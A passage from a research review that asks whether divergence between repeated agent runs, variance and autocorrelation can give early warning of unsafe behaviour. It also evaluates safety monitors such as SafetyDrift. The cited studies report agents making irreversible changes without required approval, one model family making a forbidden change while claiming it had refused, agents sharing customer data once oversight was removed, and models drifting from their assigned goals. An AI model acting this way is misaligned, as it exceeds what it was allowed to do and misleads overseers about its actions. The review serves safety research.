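A neutral rewording could still start the same process if it changed how often the first cheat appears. Suppose it raises each agent's chance of cheating from 1% to 2%. In a team of 16, the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round rises from 15% to 28%. If the system accepts that cheat and the others copy it as readily as GPT-5.6-Luna did, the increase of one percentage point per agent becomes an increase of about 13 points in how often nearly the whole team cheats. None of the 17 experiments tested a neutral rewording,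 so its effect on each agent's chance of cheating is unknown.

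## Whether sensitivity measures can warn of unsafe drift

Most of the measures described so far record only how much runs differ, not whether they do harm. A model can write two very different stories without doing harm, or take the same harmful steps in both runs. A safety indicator must give usable warning of harmful behaviour before it happens. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty isn't a safety signal by default, and that developers should check any such score against records of actual harm. Its experiments used navigation tasks, but the advice applies equally well to divergence between runs.

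### Five tests for an indicator

- It tracks harm, and not just difference.
- It warns early enough for someone to act.
- It separates safe runs from unsafe ones well enough that most responses to an alarm are worthwhile.
- It gives similar answers with another reasonable distance measure or another model.
- It is cheap enough to use.

Separating safe from unsafe runs is hard when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations turn harmful, and an alarm flags 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 14% of its 575 alarms are correct. That share would be 64% if one conversation in ten turned harmful, and 1.6% if one in a thousand did.

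Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews the flagged conversations, they can find most of the harmful ones by reading 575 instead of 10,000. Stopping the agent automatically would be much worse, because six of every seven stops would interrupt harmless work. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measured the effect of unnecessary interventions on tasks that use several apps. Intervening at a random step in runs that had succeeded lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for a Gemma model and 0.32 for a Qwen model.

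The 5% false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole conversation. An alarm with an independent 5% chance of going off wrongly at each turn would flag 64% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Even if it caught every harmful conversation, fewer than 2% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful.

Many studies report an AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks bad runs above good ones. If the scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of bad runs while falsely flagging 5% of good ones requires an AUROC of about 0.96. A score with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch only about 35% of bad runs at the same false-alarm rate.

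### Three candidates

The table shows how three kinds of measure do on the five tests. The condition-type score combines margin, displacement and gain, and Hu and colleagues used it to predict wrong answers. The live scores are a model's position on the Assistant Axis and Recursive Semantic Divergence, which forecasts how much future runs will disagree.

| Test | Condition-type score for a prompt | Finite-time exponent from paired runs | Live score |
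|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm | Tested on wrong answers | Not tested | Persona position correlates with harmful answers; forecast disagreement not tested on harm |
| Warns early | Before the first action, but only about the next token | After several turns | At every turn |
| Separates good from bad runs | AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 on the main multiple-choice test | Unknown | Persona position explains 15% to 27% of the variation in harm |
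| Holds across measures and models | Needs a range of layers chosen for each model | Depends on the distance measure | Needs a new axis or trained network for each model |
| Affordable | Two short calculations, but needs hidden vectors and the right answer | At least doubles the cost, before any reruns | One small calculation per turn |

Condition-type scores predict errors best, but they don't show which way a change pushes the model. Hu and colleagues prove that two hidden differences with the same length and gain can move an answer in opposite directions. In a safety setting, a fragile prompt could therefore be one where a small change turns a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

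Growth exponents are hard to use for early warning because estimates from a few turns are noisy. Suppose the measured distance between two runs has random errors of about 20% at each turn, which is optimistic for text. The standard error of the fitted exponent is then 0.063 per turn after five turns and 0.022 after ten. A true exponent of 0.05 would be smaller than the standard error after five turns and just over twice the standard error after ten. If the runs stay close and then separate at a single token, as they did in the experiments of Jaca and colleagues, the exponent gives no warning. The exponent is also a poor guide to outcomes, since committees with nearly the same exponent differed greatly in how often their decision changed.

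Live scores are the most practical, and a forecast can replace some of the compute-heavy reruns. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) treats rerun consistency and sensitivity to changed inputs as quantities a separate predictor can learn. But a forecast of disagreement can only be as useful for safety as the disagreement it predicts.

### What repeated runs can expose

The best argument for measuring divergence is that an agent can act safely in one run and unsafely in another run of the same task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company, with 2,128 runs in total. A program compared the company's database before and after each run and counted damage when the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board to approve a change. Llama 3.3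 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32.

No combination of model and task caused damage on every run. Among the combinations in the development set that sometimes caused damage, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. At Opus's damage rate of about 16%, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. One model family made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, so a distance based on the agent's words could have placed a harmful run close to a safe one.

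These results support repeated testing more than they support a divergence score. Anyone who reruns a task many times can count the harmful runs directly. A divergence score would be worth computing only if it identified the dangerous task after two or three runs, before the harm itself was likely to appear. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) likewise reports that the number of set-ups found to be vulnerable rises as runs are repeated. That number can't fall, because it includes any set-up that fails at least once, but the study also found that some failures needed rarer paths.

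Refusals give more direct evidence of a link between instability and harm. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, with 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, the answers to 18% to 28% of the requests fell into more than one category (refusal, partial help or compliance). The stability of a request is the share of its answers in the most common category. Within each model, less stable requests got more compliance, with correlations between stability and compliance of −0.47 to −0.70.

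Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the models mostly refused and a request that gets compliance in 20% of runs can't have a stability above 0.8. The comparison between models also shows the opposite pattern. The most stable model, Gemma 3 12B, had the lowest refusal rate (78.5%), while Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of requests and was among the least stable. Llama 3.1 8B was least stable on copyright requests, where a changing answer may reflect real doubt about whether the request is harmful, and most stable on requests about self-harm.

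Disagreement between runs also predicts ordinary errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. The variation between runs predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four agents, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared actions only when the agents were in equivalent situations, and reached an average AUROC of 0.81 across three sets of tasks, compared with 0.77 for asking the agents how confident they were.

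However, the useful predictions came late, from completed runs. Mehta's agents often diverged early, but agreement at the second step predicted the final result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, close to guessing. The classifier in *From Uncertainty to Action*, which detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, also used completed runs.

### When spread and harm disagree

A split of errors into two parts shows what a spread measure can and can't detect. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write

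error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. On a pass-or-fail score, it is 0.8 for an agent that fails each task 20% of the time, and 0 for one that always fails the same tasks and passes the rest.

The same calculation works for harm, with a harmful run counted as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If the chance that a run is harmful is h, the bias² is h² and the variance is h(1 − h), which add up to h. The probability that exactly one of two independent runs is harmful is 2h(1 − h).

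| Chance that a run is harmful | Chance that two runs disagree | Share of the harm due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% |
| 98% | 4% | 2% |

Even a perfect measure of disagreement about harm can't distinguish an agent that is harmful 10% of the time from one that is harmful 90% of the time. Real divergence scores are worse because they also include differences unrelated to harm.

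*History Anchors* (2026) reports a test in which four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, continued scenarios whose earlier steps had been harmful. The models never chose an unsafe action under a neutral system prompt, but they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios when the prompt included one more sentence asking for consistency with the earlier behaviour. A score for agreement between reruns could be high under both prompts. Comparing behaviour under the two prompts would show the change, but the added sentence is a new instruction rather than a neutral rewording.

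Disagreement between runs can't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. In Mehta's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent than Llama 3.1 70B, but 61% of its errors were on questions where its runs followed at most two different paths, compared with 25% of Llama's errors. However, about 30% of the consistent answers counted as wrong on hard questions were correct but in a different form.

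A rare harmful branch has the opposite problem. If one run in a hundred deletes a customer's records, only about 2% of pairs of runs include exactly one deletion. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, these pairs can add at most about 0.02 to the average distance. A sample of 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing no deletion.

Harmless variety can easily produce a larger measured effect than unsafe drift. If a model is asked twice for a short story, the hero may die in one version and survive in the other. A measure based on contradiction, such as the one behind Recursive Semantic Divergence, could give this pair the maximum distance. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting the effects of an agent's stored memory, partly avoids this problem by scoring two kinds of change separately. Action drift means the agent chose a different tool, different arguments or a different order of execution,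 while outcome drift means the consequences for security or for the task changed. The paper notes that action drift alone doesn't establish whether the change matters.

An agent should also change its behaviour when the meaning of a request changes. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests this by varying the risk in a scenario. In one case, models at first held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outside party, but shared it once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. Removing oversight made the agent act unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where it had originally acted safely. A change of the same size towards more caution would have been an improvement. An indicator therefore needs to measure the direction of a change as well as its size, and it shouldn't reward an agent for ignoring a new danger.

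The case for spread measures would be stronger if most serious failures came from variance. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error in longer runs. They took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and safety questions. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because when they split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half had a higher variance share but similar accuracy.

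Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they calculated bias only on tasks with a known correct answer. They warn that bias could dominate when developers train a model on a badly specified goal. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but the trend towards inconsistency on the hardest ones was noisy. A large variance also doesn't by itself show that small differences grew from step to step.

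### Goal drift in long runs

Studies of goal drift measure a harmful or unwanted change directly. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four older models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news stories and emails pushed the agent towards another, such as cutting emissions. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its original goal, then

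drift = φ(run without pressure) − φ(run with pressure), or 0 if this is negative

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it has a drift of 0.2.

With 20 seeds and a plain statement of the goal, average drift was 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Because negative values count as zero, random variation between runs raises the average score slightly. An agent that didn't drift would still average 0.04 if the difference between its two runs varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1.

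Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit task with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found practically no drift over 30 steps except in GPT-4o-mini. They used a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself:

drift at step t = ½ − ½ · (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

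The result changed when the newer models took over a portfolio and conversation from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal over the next ten steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it, although GPT-5-mini did so consistently only when the prompt made it explicit that the budget included stocks it already held. In a longer version where the agent had to switch goals partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

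In practice, two runs that both continue a drifted history may settle on a bad state, staying close together while both pursue the wrong goal. The drift that Dongre and colleagues saw level off would raise the same concern if it levelled off at a harmful point. But Menon and colleagues also saw large differences between runs of the same model after the takeover, which they take as a sign that resistance to drift is brittle. Measuring the spread between runs might therefore have identified some of the vulnerable models. Neither goal-drift study was designed to test this, and both deliberately pushed models in one direction, unlike a neutral rewording.

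### Variance and autocorrelation as early warnings

Ecologists and climate scientists use another kind of warning, which needs only one run. A system that is close to tipping into a different state often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect known as critical slowing down. A simple model is

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise

where x is the distance from the resting state and a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. The correlation between successive values, or autocorrelation, is a, and the variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large. The exponent of this system is ln a, which rises from −0.69 to −0.11. These statistics can therefore show a restoring force weakening before the exponent becomes positive.

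The method normally needs long records. With 20 turns and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.19, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) tried the method on 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. The study tracked several quantities, including how much the words of successive messages differed, and calculated their variance over a moving window of five turns. The trends before an attack differed slightly from those at the end of civil discussions.

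For the quantities with a clear difference in variance, the variance fell over the last five turns, and fell faster before an attack, whereas the theory predicts a rise. Litchiowong suggests that the variance peaks earlier and then collapses as the conversation tips, but an alarm for rising variance would have missed this pattern. The autocorrelation of the word differences did rise before attacks.

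The warning was also weak. Using the first 60% of each discussion, a classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with about 0.55 for simpler features such as rudeness. The variance in how differently the speakers used emotional language was clearly informative only in the final window. When the window was moved back one turn, the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and when it was moved back two, the effect disappeared. On 1,169 Reddit discussions, only one of the four reported indicators differed clearly.

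Work on other systems also suggests caution. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports failing to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, notes that variance and autocorrelation can both rise without a tipping point nearby, just because the noise changes. This could happen in a conversation when the user moves from short factual questions to long essays. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many dimensions, stable movement in some directions can hide growing variance in the direction that matters. A language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and nobody yet knows which of them to watch for most kinds of harm. There seems to be no published test of variance and autocorrelation as warning signs in language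 model agents.

### The closest direct test

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) hypothesises that small inconsistencies grow into unsafe behaviour in agents that use tools over many turns. But no published study seems to have tested whether the rate at which paired runs diverge, or a condition-type score for the prompt, predicts later safety violations.

The closest work, *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), predicts violations from a single run. It describes an agent's state by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this state into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". *SafetyDrift* uses 285 runs of Claude Sonnet to estimate a table P of the chances of moving between levels in one step. The chance of a violation within n steps is an entry of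 Pⁿ, the product of n copies of P. Its monitor uses a separate table for each category of task and raises an alarm when this chance is too high.

In 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the runs without a violation. If only 1% of runs contained a violation, about 7.5% of alarms would be correct at the same rates.

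Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in every research and communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of programming and system administration tasks. Flagging every run in the first two categories, before the agent had done anything, would have caught 97% of violations with 12% false alarms. The violation labels are also rough, because the rules are based on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote. An agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email can count as a violator even if it removed the sensitive data first.

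Even so, this monitor comes closer to passing the five tests than any divergence score, because it tracks quantities directly connected to harm, such as access to passwords. It also doesn't need a second run and takes almost no compute. It is unclear whether divergence could add anything to it.

### An experiment that would test the idea

A suitable experiment would use tasks in which a program can verify the harm, as Khurdi's database comparison does. Each task would have an original prompt, several neutral rewordings checked by people, and a version that raises the risk. The neutral rewordings would be used to calculate the condition-type scores and exponents. The riskier version would show whether agents score well only because they ignore every change to the prompt.

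The researchers would rerun every version to find out how often harm occurs without any change. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) does this by running each original task five times and keeping only those with no harm in any run. Five runs are too few for rare harms, since a task with a 16% chance of harm in each run would pass this check 42% of the time.

Every score would use only the steps before the first harmful action. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors, cuts each harmful run at that point and gives the monitor the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of what remains. Safe runs must be cut to similar lengths, because otherwise a monitor could tell the two kinds apart by length alone.

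Tests of a divergence score should compare it with simple alternatives, such as the type of task, the tools used so far, and the number of harmful runs seen in the same number of reruns. The score would pass only if it improved on these for new tasks and new models, and did so with more than one distance measure. A score that couldn't predict which particular run would go wrong might still rank tasks well enough to help testers decide where to look.

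Such a study would have to be large. If 1% of runs were harmful, it would take 10,000 runs to collect about 100 harmful ones, and a measured detection rate of 80% would still be uncertain by about 8 points either way. At $7 a run, the average cost of a search for harmful behaviour with Claude Opus 4.6 in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, the total would be $70,000. Researchers could reduce the cost by choosing tasks in which harm is more common, but they would then need to recalculate the share of correct alarms using a realistic rate of harm.

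A last stage would test whether acting on the alarms prevents harm. One group of agents would get real alarms, another would get equally many alarms at random times, and a third would get none. The random alarms are necessary because an interruption alone can change behaviour. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), replacing the warnings with irrelevant text raised the safety score of Qwen3.5-27B by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. With the warnings fully reversed, the agent scored 90.1 on safety but completed only 13.7% of its tasks. An agent that does almost nothing will rarely do anything unsafe, so the experiment would have to count completed tasks as well as harm.
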